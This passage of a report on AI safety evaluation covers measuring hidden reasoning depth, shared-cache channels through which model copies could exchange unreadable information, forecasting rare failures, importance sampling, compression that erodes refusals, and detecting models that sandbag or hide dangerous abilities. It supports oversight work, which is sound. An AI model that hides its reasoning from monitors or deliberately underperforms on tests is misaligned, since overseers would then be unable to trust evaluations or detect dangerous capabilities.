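- test regularly whether their models can reason or communicate without monitors noticing, and give outside experts the full results,
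- publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, including how they weigh performance against readability.

Outsiders would verify the depth figures without needing to see the designs. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough. A company could also state its depth as a multiple of an open model's. Redwood Research accepts that this would disclose some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it. Engineers can also calculate depth before training starts, when the design is still easy to change.

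One objection is that a small number of sequential steps per token can still add up to a long chain. A transformer caches intermediate results for earlier tokens. In the standard design, each layer uses only what lower layers produced for those tokens, so the chain can't grow longer than the stack of layers. Some looped designs save memory by letting several loops share the same cache space. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token, and the first loop on each new token can read what the sixth loop stored for the previous token. Each token then adds about five loops to the chain, so the chain can reach about 5,000 loops after 1,000 tokens, even if the visible text is all filler.

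A correct calculation over the whole response would include this chain, so the objection applies more to how a company reports depth than to the definition. Sharing caches between copies of a model is a harder case. Redwood Research concedes that the copies could exchange a lot of unreadable information this way with only a small increase in depth, so it wants companies to also describe how their agents communicate.

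Low depth doesn't guarantee readable text either. In Redwood Research's version of the measure, tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from human-made material, even if later training has made its reasoning hard to follow. This makes the measure easy to apply, but someone still has to check whether people can understand the text.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A capacity limit often causes an error on every input of one rare type. If one input in 10,000 is of that type, the chance that n random tests include no such input is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

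| Random tests | Chance of missing the failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

A developer who runs 3,000 tests will therefore probably see a perfect score. That score supports only an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, or one in 1,000 here. At a million requests a day, a failure rate at that limit would produce 1,000 failures daily, while the true rate would produce 100.

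*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. It estimates the rate by repeating 90 prompts to collect 9,000 answers from each model. Repetition helps find failures that appear in only some answers to the same prompt, but it does little to find failures tied to a rare type of input. If a type makes up one in 10,000 inputs, 90 random prompts have less than a 1% chance of including it.

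### Forecasting from near misses

A test without failures can still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each prompt leads to the unwanted behaviour, even if p is far below 1%. They convert p to the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. The highest scores tend to rise by a fixed amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

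On the original scale, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase. In this invented example, it halves.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 22% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, yet could predict that the worst prompt out of 100,000 would fail about one time in five.

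Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average and spread of all the scores. The experiments covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, and the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones.

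The method works only if the riskiest common prompts resemble the riskiest rare ones, and a capacity limit can easily break this assumption. The linear classifier for the stair light is right in three of the four switch positions but assigns the wrong answer a probability close to 1 in the last, and testing only the first three would not reveal this error.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast error into random noise, error from tails that curve instead of following a line, and error from rare types of input that the test lacks. Noise tends to make forecasts too high, while missing input types make them too low. In a test on real user prompts marked as toxic, where a failure was a reply that began with an offensive word, the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights.

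Their remedy is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, use the test to forecast the deployment, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

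A model can become less safe even as forecasts of its behavior become more accurate. In one run without a safeguard against raising the risk, the forecast improved while the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method also needs training inputs that include the rare types. A developer who has those inputs could test the model on them directly, so the method is mainly useful when many small tests will follow. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of at most 8 billion weights.

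### Testing the likely types directly

With 3,000 tests, an evaluator can try each of 1,000 suspect input types three times. This will reveal any type on the list where the model always fails, however rare that type is in use. Based on the earlier signs of limited capacity, the list could include rare classes, long inputs, rules with exceptions, pairs of similar inputs that need different answers, and inputs on which a compressed copy of the model does worse.

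The tester then has to correct for oversampling some types of input. Suppose the type that makes up one input in 10,000 in normal use makes up 300 of 3,000 tests, and all 300 fail. That is 1,000 times its normal share, so each failure counts as 1/1,000. The total is 0.3 failures in 3,000 tests, which is the true rate of 0.01%. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that causing many severe failures on purpose may itself be dangerous.

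Software can also search for failing inputs. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare ever to occur, or miss common ones because it tries the wrong inputs. A developer with enough budget should use both forecasts and targeted tests, because forecasts fail when rare inputs are unlike common ones, and targeted tests fail when nobody thought of the right type of input.

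### When the model changes after the test

The fifth premise of an inability argument covers changes after testing, such as further training, new tools or compression. Compression usually removes abilities, so a finding that the model can't do something is fairly likely to remain true afterwards. A finding that the model reliably refuses is less likely to remain true, because pruned and quantised networks often lose rare skills first, and refusing an unusual dangerous request may be one of those skills. This concern about refusals is inferred from results on medical images and rare words, which didn't measure refusals.

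Average scores would hardly change if a model became worse at refusing a rare type of dangerous request. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, and one in 10,000 is of this type. If compression lowers the refusal rate on these requests from 99.9% to 99%, harmful answers rise from 10 a day to 100, but the share of all requests handled properly falls by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

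The original and compressed versions should therefore answer the same dangerous prompts, and the tester should count the prompts on which they differ. If the compressed version fails on eight prompts that the original handled well, and the original fails on one that the compressed version handled well, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Taylor and colleagues used to confirm that their models were holding back.

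Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow methods of "unlearning" a dangerous skill may hide it instead of removing it. Before claiming that the edited model lacks the skill, the developer should fine-tune it on a demonstration to see whether the skill returns, and repeat the test on the version that users will receive.

### Judges with limits of their own

Developers can rarely read every answer, so they use other models as judges. Some judges grade test results, and others, called reward models, supply the scores a model learns from in training. Both kinds are networks of limited capacity, and their errors can be as systematic as those of the models they judge.

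In the auditing games, an AI agent read transcripts from Baobab, an honest model, and reported strong evidence of sandbagging. Part of its reasoning was that a score of 49.9% was suspiciously close to one half. Asking such an agent again wouldn't help if its error is systematic.

If a judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers, the proportion it flags is q = s·p + f·(1 − p), where p is the true failure rate. Solving for p gives

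p = (q − f)/(s − f).

If a judge catches 90% of failures (s), wrongly flags 2% of good answers (f), and flags 2.5% of all answers (q), the true failure rate is about 0.6%, so most of the flagged answers were fine. The correction needs separate values of s and f for each type of input, because a judge that catches 90% of failures overall may catch none on one rare type, and the corrected rate would then miss those failures. People should label a sample of every important type, including answers that the judge passed.

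A weak reward model does more lasting damage. If the linear classifier for the stair light rewards a larger network for agreeing with it, the network learns to answer "off" when only the lower switch is up, even though it could represent the true rule. The classifier's limited capacity has given the network a wrong objective, and adding weights to the network would only help it copy the mistake.

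### The cost of a wrong verdict

A developer who mistakes a bad objective for a capacity limit may pay for a larger network that pursues the same objective more effectively. In a safety evaluation, the same mistake leads the developer to conclude that a network lacks a dangerous ability when it has the ability but does not use it. The developer then omits safeguards that are needed when a new prompt or a little training elicits the ability.

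The reverse mistake leads developers to retrain a network that can't represent the answer. New rewards or examples may then move the errors to another type of input. If the tests don't cover that input, the score improves and the problem looks fixed. An honest but limited model may also come under suspicion, as Yew did, which delays its release and takes time evaluators need for other models.

These two mistakes rarely do equal harm. If releasing a model with a hidden dangerous ability would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly withholding a harmless one, releasing a model makes sense only when the chance that it has such an ability is below about 1%. The evaluators who recommended releasing Cedar had put that chance at 25%.
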